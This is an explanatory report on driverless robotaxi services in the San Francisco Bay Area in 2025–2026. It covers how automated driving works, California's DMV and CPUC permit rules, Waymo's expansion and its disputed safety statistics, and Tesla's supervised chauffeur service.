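# The Uber, Nuro and Lucid driverless robotaxi and its Bay Area rivals Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

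## What a robotaxi is and what California requires before it may carry passengers

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for hire while software does the driving. A rider orders one through a phone app, and it arrives with either an employee or nobody in the driver's seat. By late 2026, three robotaxi projects were under way in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, already sold rides in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla, the electric-car maker, was pursuing its own service. On 24 November 2026, Uber, Nuro and Lucid announced that they had begun testing a robotaxi on the area's public roads with nobody at the wheel. Uber is a ride-hailing company, Nuro develops driving software, and Lucid builds the car.

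Each company's progress depended on its engineering and on two state agencies. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy automated cars on the state's roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers in them and charge fares. A federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), handles safety defects.

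### How the software drives

An automated driving system consists of the sensors, computer and software that drive the car. State regulations, cited in the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft ruling of September 2026, define an autonomous vehicle as one whose technology can perform the driving task without a person's active control or monitoring. A car that steers and brakes for itself but needs a human to watch the road throughout therefore does not meet this definition, however rarely that human steps in, and the permits for automated vehicles do not apply to it.

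Most systems work through four stages and repeat them many times a second. Suppose a robotaxi is approaching a double-parked delivery van, with a cyclist between the two. Cameras pick up colours, signs and signals. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar uses laser pulses in a similar way to produce a three-dimensional outline of the scene. Tesla relies on cameras and does not use lidar. The software combines the readings and works out where the car is, often using a detailed stored map. It also labels the objects around the car, in this case a stationary van and a bicycle moving at twelve miles an hour.

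The software then predicts what each road user might do over the next few seconds and estimates how likely each possibility is. The cyclist will probably swing left around the van, but might brake behind it. In the planning stage, the software compares many possible paths and speeds, rejects those that risk a collision or break a traffic law, and ranks the rest by safety margin, progress and comfort. The best choice is probably to slow down and leave the cyclist room. In the control stage, it turns the chosen path into steering angles and brake pressure, and corrects for any gap between where the car should be and where it is.

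An error early in this chain affects the later stages. If the software mistakes the cyclist for part of the van, the prediction stage won't predict the cyclist's movements, and the car may accurately follow a bad path. Some developers train a single neural network to cover several stages. That removes some of the hand-offs but makes it harder for engineers to find which step went wrong.

No automated driving system can drive everywhere, so each has an operating domain (regulators call it an "operational design domain"). This is the set of conditions in which the system is able or allowed to drive: the geographic area, types of road, speeds, weather, and time of day. A car that reaches the edge of its domain, or has a vital part fail, should bring itself to a safe stop. That is sensible on a quiet street, but a car stopped in front of a fire station can block fire engines. A good part of California's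 recent rule-making concerns cars that have stopped in the wrong place.

### Safety operators and remote assistance

A safety operator is a trained person in the driver's seat who can take over from the software. California's agencies call this person a "safety driver", and the CPUC calls a service that uses one "drivered". The operator prevents crashes, and engineers study each takeover to learn what the software would have done next. People are known to be bad at watching a machine that almost never errs, but an operator can still brake within a second or so. Without an operator, the driving system has to handle every emergency itself.

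Remote assistants are office staff who see the car's camera views and help when the software cannot settle on a course. An assistant can confirm that a row of cones closes the lane, or suggest a path around a fallen tree. The software still drives the car and has to avoid anything on that path. An assistant cannot replace a driver in the car, who could stop for a child running into the road, because the video arrives late and the assistant may be dealing with another car. The number of staff on duty also limits how many cars can get help at once. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights across a city, hundreds of cars may need advice in the same few minutes.

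Remote drivers, unlike remote assistants, operate the car's controls from a distance. California now regulates both jobs. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced licensing qualifications and training requirements for both, and the DMV's adopted text applies the same standards whether a car is being tested or is in public service.

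### The permits as they stood in late 2026

The California DMV's rewritten rules became final on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect later. The DMV had put a first version out for comment in April 2025 and revised it twice, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. A company must now test first with a safety operator, then without a driver, and only then apply for deployment, the DMV's word for running cars for the public outside a test programme. Each test phase has to cover 50,000 miles for ordinary cars.

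The new rules did not change the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Those requirements date from a 2018 decision that set up two pilot programmes and the CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020), which added two deployment programmes. Each of the four programmes depends on a DMV permit, as the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes.

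| CPUC programme | DMV permit needed first | Who rides | Fare | What the company must show the CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Testing with a safety operator | Public, with a safety operator | No | Time on California roads; quarterly reports |
| Driverless pilot | Driverless testing | Public, with a link to remote staff | No | The same, and a passenger safety plan |
| Drivered deployment | Deployment | Public, with a safety operator | Yes | The DMV permit; quarterly reports |
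| Driverless deployment | Deployment | Public, with nobody at the wheel | Yes | A passenger safety plan and a map of the operating domain; commissioners vote |

### One company's climb

Larkspur, a hypothetical company, has twenty cars and a driving system that works well on its private track. It first applies for the DMV's permit to test with a safety operator. State law requires $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee before the first test. With the permit, Larkspur may test anywhere in California and carry its own staff. If each car drives 100 miles a day, the fleet covers 2,000 miles a day and reaches 50,000 miles in 25 days.

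Larkspur also needs permission from the CPUC to carry the public. It first becomes a charter-party carrier, the legal category that also covers limousine firms. It must own or lease every car on its list unless it obtains an exemption, and the cars are subject to a 19-point inspection. Larkspur also files a 30-day attestation, meant to ensure that the fleet has had some experience of California roads before it carries passengers. Then it can enter the drivered pilot and give free rides. Future Transport-News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service* reports that Nuro took a step of this sort in 2026.

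Next, Larkspur needs the DMV's driverless testing permit to take its drivers out of the cars. The cars could previously drive anywhere in the state, but this permit limits them to places, hours, weather and speeds that the DMV approves and posts publicly. The company must have a plan for dealing with police and fire crews, update it every year, and answer their calls within 30 seconds. To carry public riders at this stage, it must join the driverless pilot, again without charging fares. The pilot requires a passenger safety plan, which explains how the company will protect riders without a driver present, and a working link between the cabin and remote staff for the whole trip.

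After another 50,000 miles, Larkspur can apply to the DMV for deployment. It then has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe. This is surely a harder test than the mileage rule. Road crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven, so 50,000 miles without a death, or even 500,000, is almost no evidence of how Larkspur compares with human drivers on fatal crashes. The mileage rule screens out companies that have barely begun, but whether the process does more than that depends on how closely DMV staff question the safety case.

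Once Larkspur has the deployment permit, it asks the CPUC for permission to charge passengers. For driverless service, it files the most demanding class of "advice letter", a formal request. Staff review the letter and draft a resolution, and the commissioners vote on it. They voted on 10 August 2023 for Waymo and for Cruise, which was then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary.

Larkspur probably could not have earned fares sooner by keeping its safety operators, even though the drivered deployment programme allows them. CPUC (2022) explained that a company with a pilot permit in good standing could convert it to join the programme, and that Cruise and Waymo could then collect fares and offer shared rides with a safety operator present. But the programme also requires a DMV deployment permit, and according to the DMV's summary of its 2026 rules, a company may apply for one only after driverless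 testing. If so, a newcomer such as Larkspur must pay for both test phases before it can earn fares from automated rides.

Approval covers only the service that Larkspur described. To expand its operating domain, the company needs the DMV's consent and must then file another advice letter with the CPUC, including a revised passenger safety plan. CPUC staff can decide on this letter without a vote, but the process can still be slow. CPUC (2026) records that Waymo filed a request on 28 January 2026, supplemented it on 15 May and obtained approval on 14 August, six and a half months after filing.

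Airports have their own procedure, which the CPUC changed in 2026. Until then it allowed driverless airport rides only in the deployment programme. Commissioner Matthew Baker's September draft proposed allowing them in driverless pilots too, if the airport consented in writing and CPUC staff issued an approval notice. Hale (2026) reported on 8 December, in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*, that the commission had voted 5–0 to allow airport service and had dropped the draft's CPUC approval step, while leaving each airport free to refuse.

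CPUC's draft would also require a company to get fresh approval from CPUC staff before adding a new car model to a driverless deployment, and would require driverless pilots to publish their operating domains. Tesla objected that operating domains contain trade secrets, while cities and airports wanted more disclosure. The draft largely followed the cities' position but limited publication to broad facts such as the map, hours and speed range. The DMV already posts most of these for driverless tests, so Tesla's objection looks weak.

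### How a permit shrinks or stops

The April rules let the DMV restrict a company's operations without suspending them outright. It can now limit the company's fleet size and where, how fast, or in what weather its cars drive. The agency used a power of this kind against Waymo in November 2026, when it barred the company's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The cars could still drive on city streets.

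Suspension is far more severe, because when the DMV suspends or revokes a permit, the company's CPUC authority also lapses automatically. In October 2023, for example, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists all three of Cruise's passenger authorisations as suspended, including the one for cars with a safety driver.

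The rules for reinstating a suspended permit are less clear. The CPUC's 2018 decision requires the commission to judge for itself whether service can safely resume. The 2020 decision says only that the CPUC permit stays suspended until the DMV has restored its own. Waymo asked the commission to let staff handle reinstatement in every programme. San Francisco's transport agency and its airport wanted staff to have that power only for drivered pilots, and only where the suspension was unrelated to safety or to misleading the public or the commission. The September draft was closer to Waymo's proposal. It would let staff restore a company's authority once the company showed that it had fixed the cause of the suspension, and refer disputed or novel cases to the commissioners.

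Less serious failures carry smaller sanctions. Police can send a company a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" when one of its cars commits a moving violation. Emergency officials can close an area electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. A new state law, SB 1246, adds fines. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) describes penalties for cars that obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (IBTimes UK, 2026) puts the maximum at $10,000 and notes that companies must provide stronger operator support from 2028. A fine of that size would matter far less to a large operator than a limit on its fleet.

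### Software recalls

Recalls fall under federal law and are separate from the state permits. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. If a manufacturer decides that a vehicle or piece of equipment has a safety defect, it has five working days to send NHTSA a description of the fault, the number of vehicles affected and the proposed remedy. It must also notify owners and repair the fault for free. NHTSA can investigate on its own initiative and order a recall if the manufacturer refuses, though manufacturers usually file before that happens. For a robotaxi, the developer of the driving system may file the recall, even if another company built the car.

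In a software recall, the company fixes the defect with new code, usually sent over the air, so the cars don't have to visit a workshop. An operator that controls its whole fleet may finish the update before the public hears of the defect. A recall still differs from a routine update because the company must formally acknowledge in a public filing that the earlier software posed an unreasonable risk on the road, and describe the fault.

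All the cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, so a fault that appears in one is present in the others, including those that have never encountered the situation that triggers it. A recall therefore counts every car with the faulty software, though most may never have malfunctioned. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 because of what one car did after one collision, and Waymo's 2026 recall of 4,488 vehicles was counted the same way. One update can fix the whole fleet overnight, but a mistake in the update would spread just as fast.

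## How Waymo built its Bay Area service, up to August 2026

In August 2026 Waymo was the only company charging for driverless rides in California, as Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* reported. The DMV had first let it test without a driver nearly eight years earlier. For much of that time Waymo was allowed to serve more of the Bay Area than it did, and the approval it won that August greatly widened the gap between the area it was allowed to serve and the area it served.

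### From testing to fares in San Francisco

Google began the project in 2009, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The California DMV issued Waymo the state's first driverless testing permit in October 2018, and in September 2021 allowed it to deploy cars with a safety operator. In February 2022 the CPUC let Waymo charge for rides with a safety operator. Waymo's employees began riding through San Francisco in driverless cars that spring. In November the CPUC admitted Waymo to its driverless pilot, which let the company offer the public free rides.

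On 12 December 2022 Waymo applied to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County, which then made up its operating domain. The commissioners approved the application by three votes to one on 10 August 2023. City officials had opposed it, partly because stalled robotaxis had got in the way of fire crews.

Cruise won the same authority at the same meeting but lost it within eleven weeks, when the DMV suspended its driverless permits over the crash of 2 October 2023. Zipper (2026) recounts in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the car dragged the trapped pedestrian about 20 feet to the kerb. Cruise settled with the victim for roughly $10 million, and California regulators fined the company after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about what happened. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

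That left Waymo with no competitors in the paid market, but its service took a while to grow. According to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*, driverless taxis carried passengers less than half a million miles a month in the state until mid-2024. Waymo dropped its San Francisco waiting list that summer, and by September 2025 the monthly total was nearly five million miles.

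### Down the Peninsula, onto the freeways and to the airports

Waymo expanded its territory three times after that first approval, each time with approval from the DMV and then the CPUC. The dates below come from the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

| Territory | DMV approval | Filed with CPUC | CPUC approval | Days from filing to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
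| San Francisco, parts of San Mateo County | Before the filing | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| More of the Peninsula, parts of Los Angeles | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| Rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, more of Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

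The 2024 approval was quick but contested. Several opponents asked the commissioners to overrule their staff's decision, but the commissioners upheld it on 20 June. A year later, nobody protested the San José application, and 23 responses supported it (CPUC, 2025).

Service followed more slowly. According to techyes, Waymo began accepting riders on 17 June 2025 in Brisbane, South San Francisco, San Bruno, Millbrae and Burlingame, and further south in Palo Alto and Menlo Park. In November 2025 it extended service to San José, creating one continuous area of about 260 square miles.

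In the same month, Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The CPUC's approval in March 2024, about twenty months earlier, had already allowed Waymo to sell rides on freeways with speed limits of up to 65 miles an hour. In the meantime, the company tried freeway trips with its own employees.

A robotaxi service that covers both San Francisco and San José needs freeways, because the cities are almost fifty miles apart and traffic lights slow the trip down the Peninsula on city streets. But at 65 miles an hour a car covers about 95 feet every second, so its sensors have to detect obstacles much further ahead. Stopping in the lane, often the cautious choice on a city street, risks a collision from behind on a freeway. Waymo suspended its freeway rides in May 2026 over faults in construction zones and began restoring them at the end of July.

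Airports control their own roads and kerbs, so a robotaxi company needs their consent as well as the state's. San José's airport admitted Waymo in November 2025. San Francisco International had already issued a permit in September 2025 that let Waymo in by stages, and some riders could use the service from January 2026. At first, Waymo dropped them at the rental car centre, a short train ride from the terminals.

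### The cars, the maps and the people on call

Waymo built its Bay Area service with the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric SUV fitted with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. Each car has 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars. According to the specification Waymo published in August 2024, the sixth generation has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, with microphones to pick up sirens. Using fewer sensors makes the system cheaper, and Waymo relies on sharper cameras and overlap between the three kinds of sensor to compensate.

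The new system goes into the Ojai, a roomy electric vehicle from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, and later into the Hyundai Ioniq 5, according to EVMagz. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* reports about 300 Ojais in the commercial fleet in 2026 and names San Francisco as one of the three markets. Nearly all of Waymo's driverless miles so far must therefore come from the older system, so Waymo's crash record is weaker evidence about the newer one.

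Both generations depend on detailed maps. Before Waymo opens an area, its cars drive the streets and record the lanes, kerbs, crossings, signs and traffic lights. In service, the car matches its lidar readings against the map, which locates it far more precisely than satellite positioning could. The map also lets the software focus on moving objects. It is least useful where the street has changed since the survey, such as at roadworks, where the system has to detect the mismatch and rely on its live sensors.

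Hubbard (2026) analysed CPUC data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* and found 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every hundred rides, or one every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so stops are increasing in proportion to miles driven.

Outsiders know less about the staff who provide remote help. During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, has suggested that remote operators may have contributed to the stoppages, and argues that no safety claim is complete without an account of the human help behind it. Waymo replied in Zipper's article that the German auditing company TÜV SÜD had found that its programme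 met industry standards. The audit doesn't settle how many cars each assistant looks after, a question the journalist Junko Yoshida raised in the same article.

### What California approved in August 2026 and what Waymo served

The approval of 14 August 2026 covers 18 counties with about 25 million residents: the nine in the Bay Area, Santa Cruz, Sacramento and Yolo, and six in Southern California. Waymo may charge for driverless rides there day and night, on city streets, rural roads and freeways, in rain, fog and hail. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Waymo获批扩大自动驾驶出租车服务 涉及加州18个县* (2026), notes one exception, for widespread snow or ice.

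The DMV had approved the same territory, and the Ojai, nine months earlier. On 1 May the CPUC's staff asked Waymo how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and protected riders during large disruptions. Waymo described its age checks, detection of minors inside the car and incident teams. Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026) reported that regulators had suspended the application until 25 September, but the decision came six weeks before that date.

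Only San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab advisory committee objected. The agency feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys, pointed to the San Francisco power cut, and wanted local governments to have a say. The CPUC's staff declined to consider these objections. They wrote that the commission had already settled local control in an earlier decision and that the DMV was responsible for road safety. The two agencies do divide the work this way, but the DMV had approved the territory a month before the power cut. In this application, the staff's own question about disruptions was apparently the main check on the risk of stalled cars.

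Few riders saw any change that month. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo's Northern California service had until then kept largely to the Peninsula and San José. The company promised to expand gradually but gave no timetable for the East Bay or the North Bay, and it was still validating its technology in Sacramento. Waymo opened its San Diego service to the public around 1 September, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). Its next filing with the CPUC listed 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 in five. Hubbard reads the list as a statement of intent because the public version leaves out the number of trips in each tract.

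Local, state and national figures for the service often appear side by side in news reports, and they have different dates.

| | Bay Area | California | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides per week | No separate figure | About 357,000 (September 2026) | 500,000 paid (March 2026) |
| Fleet | More than 1,200 (September 2026) | No separate figure | About 3,000 (May 2026) |
| Area served | About 260 square miles (November 2025) | No separate figure | More than 1,400 square miles (May 2026) |

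The Bay Area fleet figure comes from Waymo and was reported by Gazetteer SF, which put the fleet at more than 800 a year earlier. The national ride count also comes from Waymo, and eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* reported it alongside a goal of one million rides a week. The national fleet and area figures come from 凤凰网.

According to Hubbard's state figures, September was Waymo's busiest month in California, with 1.53 million rides, 50% more than in September 2025. But July and August were weak, and rides for the quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter, while the cars drove 18% more miles. The cars carried no passenger for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. Waymo's fleet had grown, and the company may have been adding cars faster than customers or sending them to prepare new territory.

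### The safety figures

On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers over 271.3 million miles driven with no human driver on board up to the end of June 2026, including 82.4 million in the Bay Area. It reports about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 or so it estimates human drivers would have had. It also reports about 183 crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer than the estimate of about 1,024 for human drivers.

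The crash rates for human drivers come from police crash reports and official estimates of the miles people drove in the same areas. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It gives extra weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because denser parts of a city tend to have more crashes per mile.

Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for unreported crashes. It uses NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, which raises the human rate to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo's cars. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower than that. The serious-crash comparison does not include this adjustment.

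Waymo takes the data on its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of every operator. It counts crashes regardless of fault and grades each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo or the Waymo was legally parked, because police statistics would not count the vehicle either. For example, it would exclude a crash in which two other cars hit each other while avoiding a robotaxi that had braked suddenly.

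A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or the vehicles involved in them. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. Waymo correctly uses the second rate for humans, because it counts its own crashes per Waymo vehicle.

The number of serious crashes is very small. If such crashes happen at random, a count of three is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, which is 85% to 99% below 58. The count could also rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, and marks it "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication. If two late reports showed serious crashes, the estimated reduction would fall from 95% to 91%.

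### The dispute over the comparison

Waymo's employees wrote most of the research behind these numbers. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper in January 2026 that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and did not have the raw data. Waymo answered that it publishes its crash lists, mileage and locations for anyone to download. Timothy Lee, a journalist consulted for The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, could think of nothing obvious that the company was holding back, but agreed that outsiders should do more of the analysis.

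In July 2026 an outside body, the American road-safety research group Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reviewed the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents off public roads, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of this kind per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

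The injury figure is close to Waymo's own. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. These figures cover different years, and many police-reportable crashes injure nobody. The IIHS total is also based on just 64 driverless crashes across four cities. Still, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco for collisions of any consequence is probably smaller than the headline figure suggests.

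The IIHS study is also not wholly independent of the company. Waymo supplied the mileage voluntarily, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that its competitors do not, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort these descriptions by whether a reasonable person would have called the police. In 46% of the crashes where the federal form named a police agency, the model classified the crash as too minor to report and the description never mentioned the police. Researchers who sort crashes by reading the descriptions may therefore miss some. Injury counts are less affected because the form records injuries in a separate field.

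Jang avoided the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of how often crashes happened. Single-vehicle crashes and turns across another vehicle's path each made up a smaller share of driverless crashes, across all operators, than of human crashes. In the more severe rear-end collisions, another vehicle hit the driverless car about eight times as often as the reverse. Waymo's figures show a similar pattern, with rear-end collisions accounting for nearly half of its injury crashes. It claims a reduction of only 48% for these, against 96% for collisions at junctions. Abrupt braking by the driverless car could cause some rear-end collisions, though Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

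Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that empty cars complicate any comparison of injuries because they have no occupants to hurt. Jang found that 14% of crashes involving an empty driverless car injured someone, against 44% when the car was occupied and 66% for human-driven cars. Empty cars explained about 42% of the difference in severity. Waymo replies that its figures include pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether the Waymo is occupied, fell by the same 82%. The airbag figure is a good answer to the suggestion that empty cars explain the whole result, but empty cars probably do make the injury figure look somewhat better.

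Other critics object to using the average human driver as the benchmark. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. Waymo says that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It does have one tougher comparison, from a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than all human drivers. The tougher comparison accounts for the advantage of a modern car, but its human group still includes drunk drivers.

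It is not yet clear whether Waymo's death rate is higher or lower than that of human drivers. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, while Americans drive around 80 million miles per death. Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash. On those figures, Waymo has the higher death rate, but two crashes are too few to support that conclusion. By the same calculation of chance as before, the true rate could be anywhere from about a sixth of the human average to more than four times it. Raifman agrees that the mileage is too small, and so does Waymo, which reports deaths only in combination with serious injuries. Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles, more than seven times Waymo's total to June 2026.

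Waymo also changes its software often, and Koopman thinks it should restart its mile count after each major update. The company prefers to pool its miles because smaller samples would provide weaker evidence. Recent California figures are somewhat reassuring. Hubbard reports 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, including even the slightest contact, which is the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record.

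Waymo's published figures compare its cars with people driving on surface streets in the same districts. Liu's objection, that it is unfair to compare Waymo's miles, mostly on urban streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less, with human driving in general, therefore largely does not apply to them. However, Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. It also has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison and leaves freeways out, so the 95% and 82% figures do not measure how safely its cars drive on the freeways it opened to passengers in November 2025.

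## Tesla's robotaxi effort in the Bay Area and elsewhere, 2025 to 2026

Tesla sold rides around the Bay Area in 2026 in cars it called robotaxis, but each had a person in the driver's seat who was legally the driver. California requires Waymo to report its trips, miles and collisions, which gives critics data to work from, but it did not require such reports from Tesla. By then, Tesla had begun carrying passengers in Texas and Florida with no one in the driver's seat.

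### What Tesla was running in the Bay Area

The person at the wheel uses Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the driver-assistance software that Tesla sells to its customers. It steers, brakes and follows a route, but a person has to watch the road, which makes it "Level 2" on engineers' scale from zero to five. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) says the person behind the wheel remains responsible at all times. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), published in July, lists the Bay Area as the only active market with a "Safety Driver". Electrek (2026) reported in August that a human was still in the driver's seat.

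On 23 October 2026 the California DMV listed Tesla Robotaxi LLC, a Tesla subsidiary, among 26 companies that could test automated cars with a safety operator. On 5 November the DMV listed six companies with permission for driverless testing and four with deployment permits. Tesla was in neither group, so it had no authority to operate its cars in California without drivers.

The DMV's lists do not include pending applications, but a DMV spokesperson said in February that Tesla had not applied for driverless testing, and the department later told InsideEVs that it had received nothing new. Any application would require 50,000 logged test miles. Reuters' *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit* (2026) found that Tesla logged none in the state in 2025, for the sixth year in a row. CBT News puts Tesla's total since 2016 at 562 miles. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit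 Holders in California* (2026) reports that all permit holders together logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

Tesla's passenger trips do not count toward the mileage requirement, because they are driver-assistance miles and Tesla does not log them as tests. The requirement is very unlikely to be what has held the company back, since a small fleet could meet it within a month. Part of the explanation may be that Tesla does not want to disclose how often its drivers take control. The DMV publishes that figure for safety operators during tests, and Tesla does not release one for its Bay Area drivers.

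### A chauffeur service with a robotaxi's name

Tesla applied to the CPUC in November 2024 for a charter-party carrier permit, the kind that limousine firms hold, and received it in March 2025. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that this permit alone would not let Tesla run automated rides, with or without someone behind the wheel. It is only a prerequisite for the CPUC's separate robotaxi programmes, which Waymo had joined and Tesla had not.

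The Bay Area service started in July 2025, at first for invited riders. NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock* describes it as a chauffeur service whose drivers use FSD, and notes that Tesla described it the same way in its disclosures to customers. By October, Tesla was telling investors that the service covered most Bay Area cities, according to AlphaStreet.

Tesla could charge fares from the start because its charter permit allows it. Some companies with more automated cars could not. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was carrying passengers in San Francisco without drivers in August 2026, but Road to Autonomy reports that those rides were still free because Zoox was in the CPUC's pilot programme. Tesla also did not have to file the quarterly reports that Waymo and Zoox must file.

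Under this arrangement, Tesla can sell rides in California only if its software is driver assistance, so it cannot treat the cars as autonomous. The CPUC told Electrek that Tesla may not carry the public in an autonomous vehicle, paid or unpaid, even with a driver. The agency confirmed in 2026 that nothing had changed.

Tesla has described the service more loosely to investors. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, it said that it had launched a Bay Area service "using Robotaxi technology", and on the earnings call it counted the area as one of two Robotaxi markets. Electrek's *Tesla is trying to deceive investors* objected that Tesla had no licence for automated taxis and so could not have launched a robotaxi service there. Tesla's phrase is misleading about the service, because in the Bay Area someone still has to watch the road, though it is defensible as a description of the code,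 since Tesla says that its robotaxis and its customers' cars run broadly similar software.

Pat Tsen, a deputy executive director of the CPUC, confirmed in a March 2026 podcast interview that Tesla was "not operating an autonomous vehicle service" (Electrek, *California regulator confirms Tesla is ‘not operating an autonomous vehicle service’*, 2026). Four months later, Tesla still included the Bay Area among the seven metropolitan areas where it said Robotaxi was live, though in a footnote it gave the charter permit number and said that the cars there used FSD (Supervised).

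### Cameras and other people's driving

A Waymo car measures the distance to objects with lidar and radar, and compares its surroundings with a stored map of the street. A Tesla has to work out distances and the layout of the street from the images of about eight cameras, which together cover all directions. An object that grows from one frame to the next is getting closer, and two overlapping views of it give a rough distance. A trained neural network combines such clues over time into a three-dimensional model of the lanes, kerbs and traffic around the car.

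In older versions, hand-written code then planned the car's path. From version 12, which reached customers in 2024, Tesla trained a network to go from camera images to steering, acceleration and braking. The network learns largely by imitating good drivers. Customers' cars send Tesla short clips, often of unusual scenes or of moments when the driver took over, and Tesla selects examples of good driving. Training adjusts the network's millions of internal settings until its output in each scene is close to what the good driver did. Engineers test the new version in simulation and on the road, then send it to customers' cars, which encounter new difficulties and send back the next clips.

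This takes a lot of computing. Tesla says it more than doubled its training capacity in Texas, measured in megawatts, in the first half of 2026. The computers in the cars are far smaller, and older cars have weaker ones, so Tesla "distilled" version 14 of FSD for them by training a smaller network to copy the larger one's driving. Tesla said on an earnings call that the robotaxi and customer versions share most of their architecture, according to StatementDog's transcript, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

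Tesla's cars use an ordinary navigation map to choose a route, and detect lanes and signs as they drive. Tesla therefore doesn't need to make a detailed survey before it opens an area, as Waymo does, or update one when a road crew moves a lane. But its cars have less information to use when a lorry hides a sign or the paint has worn away. Before it opens in each city, Tesla still runs test drives, applies for permits and trains fire and police crews.

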